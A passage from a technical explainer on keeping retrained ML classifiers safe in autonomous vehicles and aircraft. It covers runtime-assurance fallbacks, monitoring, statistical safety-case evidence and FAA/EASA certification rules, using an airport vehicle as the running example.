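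Tesla traced the problem to communication between two on-board chips, not to a retrained classifier. The update could interrupt that communication when a car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and produced false velocities for other vehicles, which could set off the brakes. Replaying stored images through the networks would probably not have revealed the problem unless the test also reproduced the wake-up sequence.

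In Tesla's chronology, the first sign of trouble came from customers. Drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, but they would be much slower to notice a classifier that misses one more pedestrian in a thousand. The case also shows a weakness in some safety functions. Automatic braking is meant to protect people when the driver makes a mistake, but here it depended on the same networks as the rest of the system and failed with them.

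### Fallbacks that act within seconds

Rolling back a classifier can't undo a collision, so *runtime assurance* adds a fallback that can take control before one happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual parts: a high-performance controller that engineers may not be able to verify fully, a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response, a monitor that checks for violations of safety limits, and decision logic that selects which controller's commands reach the machine.

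The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to update software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from what it calls the upgrade paradox. Critical systems often run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote the upgraded ones and the improvement has no effect, but if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

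Sha and colleagues instead let one computer lead while the others check whether the machine stays within agreed limits. The computers don't have to produce the same outputs, so a better program can run without its older neighbours overruling it. In a group of three, the others replace a faulty leader within twice the longest sampling period after a violation becomes detectable. A new program takes over in four stages:

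1. The system creates the new unit beside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live inputs and any stored state it needs. The system monitors its output but doesn't use it.
3. The system waits until this output has settled.
4. It switches the old unit off and the new one on.

The second stage is shadow running, which serves a different purpose for a classifier than for a controller. A controller's output may need to settle before it can take over smoothly, whereas a classifier's answers can be steady but wrong. Sha and colleagues also describe how to replace several units at once and restore all the old ones if any switch fails. This would suit a classifier whose monitor and planner have to change with it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

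The fallback doesn't have to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. An airport vehicle's fallback might only be able to brake. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the simpler control laws of the 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

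*Certified Control* defines the *recovery region* as the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. The fallback has to take over at its boundary. For the airport vehicle, let $d$ be the distance to an object that the laser detects, $v$ the speed, $a$ the braking deceleration and $t_r$ the reaction time. The vehicle can stop before a stationary object as long as

$$d \ge v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

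At 5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle needs 6 metres to stop. If the laser detects a kneeling mechanic at 20 metres, the vehicle has 2.8 seconds before it must brake. At half the speed, it needs 1.75 metres to stop and has 7.3 seconds before it must brake. A lower speed limit can therefore help even when nobody knows what caused the errors.

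A statistical monitor is far too slow to respond to individual dangerous errors, which the fallback has only a few seconds to handle. The betting test on true labels needed about 730 labels to detect an error rate of 10% when the limit was 7.5%. At 200 labelled encounters a day, that takes nearly four days, during which the classifier makes about 73 errors in the labelled images alone. The operator still needs the statistical monitor to decide about the update, because a vehicle with a poor classifier and a good fallback may stop constantly without ever hitting anything.

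Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a fallback for a pendulum that a small neural network balances upright on a rotating arm. They describe its state by a vector $x$, which contains two angles and their rates of change, and approximate the recovery region by

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

where $P$ is a matrix that they computed from a model of the pendulum. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks the state. If the value reaches 1, a conventional controller takes over, and the network regains control only when the value has fallen below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, the network began to lose it, and the fallback brought it back.

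The protection depends on the region being computed correctly. Nesti and colleagues checked its boundary in simulation while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states, though they note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee. A single bad command could also carry the pendulum out of the region between two checks. Strictly speaking, the monitor should therefore test the predicted next state, but Nesti and colleagues omitted this test because the problem never arose in their experiments and the region was conservative.

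### A badly trained network on a taxiway

Sensors can measure a pendulum's angles directly, but a vehicle's monitor often has to estimate the vehicle's state from the same surroundings that confuse the learned component. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents an experiment on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images. The fallback has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily on the runway.

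Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the third calculates the position from measured accelerations. The system normally uses satellite navigation. It switches to the image-based estimate if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and to the acceleration-based estimate if neither is available. A separate monitor checks whether the images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when normal operation can resume.

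The fallback can order the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on where it would stop. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary halts.

To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Because the engineers chose the faults, these tests show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail in service.

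Cofer also raises the hardest question for runtime assurance, which is whether engineers can build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, they probably can, because a satellite receiver can measure the aircraft's position without recognising anything. For a classifier, the answer depends on the decision. A fallback that relies on the airport vehicle's laser must stop for every solid object and may miss a cable lying flat on the ground, so it protects against only one kind of mistake.

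### A prototype for the decks of Navy ships

A US Navy prototype automates much of the decision about when a retrained model may take over. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues developed it as a step towards automatic tracking on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships (*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, 2023). It is meant to keep learning in service without losing what it has already learned.

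The classifier is an ensemble of small neural networks, each trained on different data. Every network returns an answer and a set of trust scores, which measure:

- how badly an autoencoder that learned from the network's training images reconstructs the new image
- how far the new image is from its nearest neighbour in those training images
- whether the most similar training images support the network's answer
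- how the network spreads its confidence over the categories, including the gap between the top two

Another network, the manager, weights the answers by these scores. Its training data include images for which none of the ensemble should be trusted. If no network is trustworthy enough during operation, the manager signals that retraining is needed. A runtime monitor compares the scores with the system's requirements and uses a stored test set to check for forgetting. It can notify people, start retraining or shut the system down.

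Each network in the ensemble has two sets of weights. The active set keeps learning from new images, and the reserved set stays the same until the active set replaces it. In effect, the active set is the candidate and the reserved set is the incumbent. Replacement requires all of the following:

1. A person has approved it, or the operator has switched off the need for approval.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
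3. The current weights don't meet the standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has switched on a setting that maximises performance.

These rules work well in most cases. With a maximum error rate of 3.5%, the airport candidate at 3.4% would replace the incumbent at 4.0%. With a maximum of 4.5%, both models would be acceptable, and the candidate would replace the incumbent only with the performance setting on. But with a maximum of 3.0%, both models would fail, and the incumbent would stay even though it is worse. The monitor could shut the system down or start retraining. If the vehicle has to keep working in the meantime, it would be better to install the candidate and restrict the vehicle.

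The rules also depend on how the system measures performance. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor can't directly measure accuracy on live images, so it uses the trust scores instead. Several of these scores come from the network's own confidence, which retraining can raise without making the answers any better.

The design includes two further parts that look ahead. A predictor would generate likely future images and simulate how the whole system handles them. A certifier would use the results to check whether the system will meet its requirements for a given period, and to estimate when it might fail and how likely that is. Goodman and colleagues left the evaluation of both parts to future work. A predictor trained only on summer images might never generate snow, even if snow is what later causes the system to fail.

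### Rotated digits

Goodman and colleagues tested the prototype on 28-by-28-pixel grey images of single digits, which they rotated and covered with varying amounts of noise. They trained one network on 80 images rotated by up to 10 degrees. It correctly classified all 1,000 digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of digits rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. In a separate test, autoencoders generally reconstructed digits worse the further the rotation was from their training range, so reconstruction errors could serve as a warning.

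In the main experiment, Goodman and colleagues started with an ensemble trained on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then rotated the digits further at each step. They varied whether the system retrained and how quickly new images replaced old ones in the training data. In the trials they call quickly changing, the rotation grew by 10 degrees a step, and neither retraining nor the speed of replacement made a significant difference.

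In the "slowly changing" trials, the rotation grew by 5 to 20 degrees a step. Retraining with fast replacement now kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. With slow replacement, or with no retraining at all, confidence fell until the monitor reported that the system no longer met its requirements.

It is hard to say why retraining helped in one set of trials and not in the other. Despite the names, the speed of change may not have been decisive, because the "slow" data could move twice as far in one step as the "fast" data. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

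Classifying objects on a ship's deck would be much harder than classifying the digits in the experiments. The digits appear one at a time, belong to ten known categories and change mainly by rotation. On a deck, aircraft and crew partly hide one another, the light and weather change, and objects may appear that were not in the training data. Goodman and colleagues plan to use images that resemble the views from the television system already installed on carriers. Until then, the experiments support the general idea of checking new weights before they take over, but provide little evidence of how well this version would work at sea.

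### Whether to retrain at all

Retraining can improve a model without improving the system that uses it. Wang and Machida, in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, call this *imperfect retraining*. They repeated part of the experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a better distance model made car detection worse. In their repeat, the detector's average precision for the 3D positions of cars fell from 44.8% to 42.6%.

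They found a similar effect in a program that sorts social media posts by topic. A new language model raised the accuracy of the first stage from 86.9% to 87.3%, but final accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. For posts about crime it fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. In both experiments the "retrained" model had a different training objective or design, so the results are better evidence about replacing a component than about training the same one on newer data.

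Wang and Machida then compare two policies in a mathematical model of such a two-stage system. The progressive policy retrains the first stage as soon as it falls below its own standard, even if the final output is still good enough. The conservative policy waits until the final output fails. In most of their calculations, the progressive policy kept the system working for a larger share of the time, but the system went longer between failures under the conservative policy.

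The longer periods follow largely from the assumption that the final output deteriorates at the same rate whether or not the first stage has already declined. Early retraining therefore can't prevent the next failure, but it has a 25% chance of causing one. With the main settings, the system works for an average of 40 time units after a full repair under the conservative policy and about 37 under the progressive one. The progressive policy makes up for this with shorter repairs, since fewer failures leave both stages below standard. In a vehicle, a poor first stage would probably make later failures more likely, which would favour early retraining.

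An operator that tests each candidate before promoting it has less to fear from a failed retraining, which then mostly wastes time and labels. Retraining is worthwhile if

$$p\,\Delta\,n\,(T - D)\,c > K$$

where $p$ is the chance that the candidate passes the test, $\Delta$ the expected fall in the error rate if it does, $n$ the number of encounters per day, $T$ the number of days that present conditions will last, $D$ the days needed for training and testing, $c$ the cost of an error and $K$ the cost of retraining and labels. If $D$ is longer than $T$, there is no benefit under present conditions.

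Suppose 60 days of winter remain, and a candidate has a 70% chance of passing the comparison and would then lower the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Ten airport vehicles together have 2,000 encounters a day. If training takes five days and the comparison ten, retraining prevents about 380 errors on average before spring. With a single vehicle, the comparison alone takes at least 100 days, so winter would end before the candidate could be deployed. The operator might still train it for next winter, but for now restricting the vehicle is the better choice.

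The operator has to estimate $p$ and $\Delta$ before it has a candidate. To do this, it can train trial versions on a quarter, half and all of the new labelled images, and test each on images kept out of training. If the error rate is still falling as the training data grow, more winter images will probably help. If it has levelled off, the operator should examine the individual errors. When snow on the lens hides the mechanic even from human reviewers, the vehicle needs a lens heater rather than a new classifier.

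## Monitoring results as evidence in a safety case

The operator of an updated vehicle usually has to convince other people, such as the airport authority, that it is still safe. For this it needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case has four kinds of parts:

- A claim is a statement that can turn out to be false, such as "the classifier misses fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters". Claims like this support a top claim, for instance that the vehicle is acceptably safe near parked aircraft at up to 5 metres per second.
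- Evidence consists of test results, operating records and calculations.
- The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim.
- Assumptions are conditions that the argument takes for granted, for example that snow lies on at most 60 days a year.

Retraining a classifier mainly affects the evidence in a safety case. Test results and operating records for the old model describe software the vehicle no longer runs. The assumption that the monitor's thresholds fit the model also fails until engineers recalibrate them. Braking tests and measurements of the laser's range still apply because the update did not change the brakes or the laser. The claims usually stay the same unless the update adds a new category, such as "dog".

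HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) describes monitoring in service as a way to check the assumptions of the safety case and find out where something needs fixing. This is a modest role, and the absence of alerts from a monitor is not proof that the update did no harm.

### From "no alarm" to "still safe"

Written out in full, that argument has six lines:

1. The monitor has raised no alarm since the update.
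2. If the update had raised the classifier's error rate by more than the tolerance, the monitor would have raised an alarm by now.
3. Therefore the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance.
4. As long as the rise stays within the tolerance, the error rate is acceptable on every slice that matters for safety.
5. If the classifier's error rate is acceptable on those slices, so is the danger to people.
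6. Therefore the updated system is still safe.

Lines 3 and 6 follow from the others, and line 1 is easy to check, so the argument depends on lines 2, 4 and 5.

Line 2 is false for some time after every update because of the detection delay. Let $h$ be the probability that an update is harmful and $q$ the probability that the monitor would have detected a harmful one by now. If false alarms are very rare, then

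$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{h(1-q)}{h(1-q) + 1 - h}$$

Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and let $q$ be the probability that the monitor would have detected the harm by now. If $q$ is 30% after the first week and the monitor has raised no alarm, the probability that the update is harmful falls from 10% to 7.2%. If there is still no alarm when $q$ reaches 90%, that probability is down to 1.1%. A monitor that has crashed has a $q$ of zero, so the absence of an alarm is then no evidence that the update is harmless. A safety case that cites the absence of an alarm should therefore also report $q$ for a stated size of harm. Engineers can estimate $q$ by replaying records with planted errors.

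Line 4 fails because the tolerance is much looser than the safety claim. At one image per encounter, a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points permits 50 additional errors in 10,000 encounters. If just one of these is a missed person, it reaches the claim's limit on missed people. Errors on rare slices are also hard to detect. Reviewers who label 200 randomly chosen images each week see about 12 crouching people in six weeks. A classifier that misclassifies 15% of crouching people would still have a 14% chance of getting all 12 right.

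### Errors and danger to people

Line 5 assumes that the error rate rises and falls with danger, but an error rate counts a needless stop the same as a missed person. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that operating records which show that software failed, but not how, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor (the person who judges the evidence) tries to use the records cautiously.

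Without a breakdown by error type, the same error count can support different bounds on the rate of missed dangers. Suppose a program that can stop the vehicle has made four errors in 50,000 decisions. The 95% upper bound on its rate of missed dangers is about one in 17,000 if all four were needless stops, but about one in 5,500 if all four were missed dangers.

Determining the type of each error takes some work. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging every decision with the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions. If the program let the vehicle continue, analysts can usually see from the recording whether that was right. If it intervened, they must reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop doesn't prove stopping was necessary. The reconstruction depends on a model of how the vehicle and other people would have behaved, so it may also be wrong.

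Even a correct count of missed people can mislead when the vehicle has a fallback. Suppose the old classifier misses ten people in 10,000 encounters, and the laser stops the vehicle for nine of them. The new classifier misses five, but most are lying or crouching low, and the laser stops the vehicle for three. The classifier's misses have halved, but the number of people neither system detects has risen from one to two.

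### Thirty thousand encounters without a miss

The operator could set the alarm aside and try to show directly that the new classifier misses fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters. Let $p$ be the probability of a miss in each encounter, and suppose that encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a miss is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

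$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a bound of one in 10,000, $n$ must be about 30,000. Any miss along the way raises the number:

| Misses so far | Encounters needed | Days at 200 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 237 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 315 |

If the operator updates the classifier every month, the count restarts with each update, because the earlier encounters tested a different model. One vehicle then collects about 6,000 encounters per version, enough for a bound of one miss in 2,000. Ten vehicles reach 30,000 encounters in 15 days, so the operator could make the claim for the second half of each month.

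These figures are optimistic. Somebody has to check every encounter for a miss, and if the checks find only 90% of misses, the operator needs about 33,000 encounters. The figures also assume that encounters are independent, and encounters on the same snowy morning aren't fully independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) gives bounds for assessors who doubt that assumption. A good classifier may also fail to qualify in time. If its true rate is one miss in 30,000 encounters, three times better than the claim requires, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss.

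Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND reached a similar but much more discouraging result for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The airport figure is smaller only because the claim concerns failures to detect people, which are far more common than deaths. A claim about deaths on the apron would be just as impractical to demonstrate.

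### Using what the assessor already believes

Operators put a vehicle on an apron only when they have some reason to think it safe. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to take account of such reasons without exaggerating them. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one in detail. The conservative version requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend. Its result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those statements would give.

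Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the classifier's rate of missed people is at most $\epsilon$, a value better than the required rate $p_r$. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly $\epsilon$ or just above $p_r$. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the guaranteed confidence that the requirement holds is

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p_r)^n}$$

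With $p_r$ at one in 10,000 and $\epsilon$ at one in 100,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Encounters without a miss | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 164 |
| 80% | 17,300 | 87 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 42 |

A strong prior belief shortens the trial considerably, but a weak one does not help. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the conservative method to road testing. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. But the same paper shows that the method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods if 43 deaths occur during testing, which is about the number expected over the roughly 5 billion miles in another of RAND's examples.

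### Carrying the old model's record over

An operator whose old classifier has a long failure-free record will want to use that record as evidence that the new one is safe. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) derives how much confidence the record can support. The assessor states a confidence $\phi$ that the new system is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. As the old system's failure-free record grows, the guaranteed confidence in the new system approaches the value given by the formula above with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$.

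Before the new system has operated, $n$ is zero and the formula gives exactly $\phi$, the operator's confidence that the update did no harm. At that point, even an endless clean record of the old classifier can't raise the operator's confidence in the new one above $\phi$. If $\phi$ is 90%, the operator would still need about 8,300 new encounters to reach 95%. If $\phi$ is 95% or more, the operator would in theory need almost none.

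The argument therefore depends on where $\phi$ comes from. The method fits most naturally when engineers add an independent safety device that can only stop the vehicle. Unless they have made a mistake, every dangerous failure of the new system is then also a failure of the old one. Retraining, however, can introduce new errors. Of 10,000 images, the airport candidate misclassifies 110 that the incumbent classified correctly.

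The operator could instead use its own record of past updates, but the formula for rare failures applies to updates too. If none of the last 20 updates did harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful updates is 14%, which supports a $\phi$ of only 86%. A $\phi$ of 95% would take 59 harmless updates, or almost five years of monthly updates. The operator would also have to know that each update was harmless to people, which is hard to show.

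The phrase "however safe the old one was" is essential, because an assessor who is only 90% confident overall that the new system is at least as safe can lose confidence in it as the old system's record improves. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues take from earlier work, confidence in the new system first rises with the old system's record, but falls after about 500 million failure-free uses. This weaker belief allows for the old system to be nearly perfect and the new one not to be good enough, and each further success of the old system makes that possibility more probable.

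A change of season with an unchanged classifier is an easier case. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that moves from winter into summer, when the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The paper treats this drop as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In the paper's example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The saving is modest, and the operator couldn't claim it in autumn, when conditions get worse. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

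The old model's record can also support a smaller claim. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), approving a new aircraft type requires confidence only in its first six months of operation with a few aircraft, not in its whole lifetime. Safe operation in that period then supports confidence in the next, with a larger fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a staged roll-out of this kind for autonomous vehicles. The aircraft argument relies partly on the belief that the software may contain no dangerous fault at all. That is hard to believe of a classifier with an error rate of 3.4%, and each retraining would return the vehicle to the first stage. Still, installing every update on one vehicle first limits how many people a bad update can endanger.

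### The objection that all miles are not alike

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises all methods that treat every mile as equivalent, including conservative Bayesian inference. If a vehicle drove mostly in easy conditions, an accident-free record is weak evidence of its safety in hard ones. Popov proposes estimating the accident probability separately for each operating condition, along with how often each condition occurs.

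In one of Popov's invented examples, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, and the forecast gets worse. The most dangerous of five conditions was expected to make up 10% of driving but accounted for 127 of the 500 miles, so its estimated share rises to about 23%. Its estimated accident probability falls from 0.66% to 0.47% per mile, which is not enough to offset the larger share. On these figures, the expected accident rate over all conditions rises by about 7%, whereas a method that pooled the miles would have counted all 500 as evidence of safety.

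The objection is sound, but the example depends on the 500 miles being typical of future driving. If test drivers deliberately looked for the most dangerous condition, its share of their miles doesn't show how common it will be in service, and the forecast should have improved. An operator should therefore estimate how common each condition is from ordinary operation, not from such tests. This separation is especially important for the airport vehicle, because a record built up between May and October contains no snow.

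### Safety cases that change with the data

Engineers traditionally complete a safety case before the system goes into service. Denney, Pai and Habli argued in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015) that the case then goes out of date. They proposed reviewing it throughout the system's life, using operational data to find where its support has weakened.

*Safety performance indicators* are measured quantities with thresholds, each explicitly tied to a particular claim or assumption. If a quantity crosses its threshold, the claim or assumption may be false and somebody has to act. The American safety standard UL 4600 calls for these indicators. At the airport, the number of snow days would be an indicator for the assumption that there are at most 60 a year. For missed people, the operator could count how often the laser stops the vehicle in front of someone the classifier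 had labelled as clear ground. These events are more common than failures of both systems at once, so counting them gives an earlier warning.

An update can make such an indicator misleading. In the laser example, these stops fall from nine to three per 10,000 encounters while the number of people who go completely undetected doubles. The indicator is valid only while the laser catches the same share of the classifier's misses, so engineers have to recheck that share after each retraining.

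For the part of the safety case that concerns the classifier itself, the University of York's method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) offers a template. It takes engineers through six stages, each of which produces evidence and a matching piece of argument:

1. Define the role of the learned component in the system and its share of the safety requirements.
2. Turn these into requirements that engineers can test on a model, such as a maximum rate of missed people at thirty metres.
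3. Justify the choice of data.
4. Justify the way the model learned from them.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers didn't use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the system.

Retraining on newer images means revisiting stages 3 to 6, but usually not stages 1 and 2. This saves some work, although most of the work is in the last four stages.

### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

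Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, developed a way to feed operating data into a safety case without pooling all conditions. It applies to a component that runs in shadow or behind a fallback, so that its errors can be counted without putting anyone at risk. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the features of the surroundings that affect the component, such as weather and time of day. Every combination of their values is a situation, for example fog at dawn.
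2. For each situation, state what the component has to achieve, such as detecting a person who is present.
3. Count the successes $r$ and failures $s$ in each situation, and convert them into a belief $b$ that the component succeeds, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$:

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

4. Estimate the chance of success as $b + a\,u$, where $a$ is the value assumed before any data arrive, normally 0.5.
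5. If the situation itself is in doubt, split the observation. When the system is 80% sure of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather.
6. Weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs to get one figure for the component, and carry the uncertainty of both along.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates settled close to the true values within 5,000 steps, and they stayed less certain for rare situations. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a modern object detector on 10,000 stored driving images. The results for people were:

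| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure looks precise but hides the detector's poor performance in fog. Combining the situations again also gave an overall estimate of 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty. The estimate of 25% in fog is rough because it is based on only 22 people. Changing the assumed starting value from 0.1 to 0.9 moves it from 22% to 28%. But an ordinary 95% interval for 5 out of 22 has an upper limit of about 45%, so the detector almost certainly does worse in fog than in clear weather. An operator could keep the vehicle out of fog at dawn and dusk or collect more images of those conditions.

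The method depends on assigning each observation to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately reassigned results from clear days to fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly after only a few reassignments, because there was so little genuine fog data to outweigh them. A vehicle whose weather sensor fails to recognise fog would also assign observations to the wrong situation.

The method never discounts old observations, so the operator has to reset the counts whenever the classifier is retrained, which again leaves almost no observations of rare situations. It also treats missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same as missing someone directly ahead. Splitting the situations more finely would help, but ten features with three values each give 59,049 situations, and the airport vehicle has only 73,000 encounters a year.

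### Re-examining only what an update touches

Redoing the whole safety case every month is hardly feasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from 2026, proposes re-examining only the parts that an update affects. Each component has a contract that states the conditions it needs and what it delivers to other components under those conditions. The safety case records which claims depend on which contracts and evidence. If engineers can show that a new version fulfils the same contract as the old one, they re-examine only that component. If the update changes what the component delivers, they have to re-examine every claim that depends on that output.

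For the airport vehicle, this would mean renewing the classifier's test results and the monitor's thresholds, but not the evidence for the brakes, the laser or the remote supervisor's radio link. The planner is harder to deal with, because engineers had tuned it to the incumbent's tendency to label half-hidden people as loose objects. A contract that limits only the classifier's error rate would allow a more accurate candidate that labels some of these people as clear ground. The contract has to include everything that other components rely on, and engineers often find out what that is only when it changes. Tesla's faulty update of 2021 came from a communication problem after a standby mode, which a contract for the neural networks would probably not have covered.

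The proposal has not yet been tested in a trial, but its main idea could also remove the need for 30,000 encounters. The operator can replace the claim about missed people with the claim that the vehicle fails to stop for fewer than one person in 10,000 encounters, and rely on both the classifier and the laser to meet it. After 6,000 encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the new classifier's miss rate is one in 2,000. The laser then only has to stop the vehicle for at least four in five of the people whom this classifier misses. Fourteen staged tests without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, and together the two results support the claim with at least 90% confidence.

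Ten vehicles collect 6,000 encounters in three days. For the staged tests, engineers would pose dummies like people chosen at random from those the new model missed in stored images. The engineers would have to repeat the tests after every update, since each version misses different people.

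## Certification rules for systems that change after approval

An operator with a complete safety case may still need somebody's permission to install an update. Aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices generally have to satisfy official requirements before anyone may sell or use them, and an approval normally applies to the product that the manufacturer presented. Retraining changes that product. Regulators can handle this in three ways:

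- **Approve a fixed version.** The approval covers one trained classifier. A retrained one is a new product and needs a new application.
- **Approve each new version.** Engineers may go on developing the classifier, but before every release they have to show that the new version still meets the requirements. They usually re-examine only what the change affects.
- **Approve a range of changes in advance.** The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass. Once the authority has agreed, an update that stays within the description and passes the tests needs no further application.

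If the airport operator retrains its classifier every month, it would have to file twelve full applications a year under a fixed-version rule, or twelve smaller ones under a rule that the authority must approve each version. With advance approval, it would file one application and then run twelve tests itself. A classifier that keeps learning while the vehicle drives can't satisfy either of the first two rules, because each version changes before anyone can examine it.

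### Learning in flight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays the same in operation, so engineers can examine it before use. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, and the FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version, so safety assurance would have to cover the learning itself.

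For learned AI, a manufacturer may record data in service, retrain the model and deploy the new version, but each version must first go through safety assurance. The aircraft's continuing safety programme covers monitoring in service and operating conditions that move outside the range the developer originally considered. The FAA points out that data from service can quickly reveal deficiencies and show how urgently they need correcting, but that the work of assuring each update limits how often updates can be released. It wants assurance methods to include proportionate ways of checking a revision, but its roadmap doesn't specify any.

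The FAA still treats learning AI as a research topic and expects that it may require new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. The FAA's roadmap is a plan and does not formally ban learning AI. Existing regulations still require applicants to show that a system performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptable, but there is no established way to show this for a system that learns in flight.

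The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its main guidance so far in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can apply it to individual certification projects. One of the paper's example applications is an automatic taxiing system from a partnership with Boeing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no person present. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't imply permission to learn in flight, since engineers can train the system fully before flight and then freeze it.

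EASA moved beyond guidance in November 2025, when it proposed rules in NPA 2025-07. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Engineers have to retrain offline and introduce new models through controlled, documented change processes. After an update, organisations would have to monitor the system continuously with measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The rules aren't binding yet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA still hadn't published its responses in September. A second proposal will then adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

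The airport vehicle may eventually come under these rules too. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking list aerodromes, safety-related aerodrome equipment and ground handling among the fields concerned.

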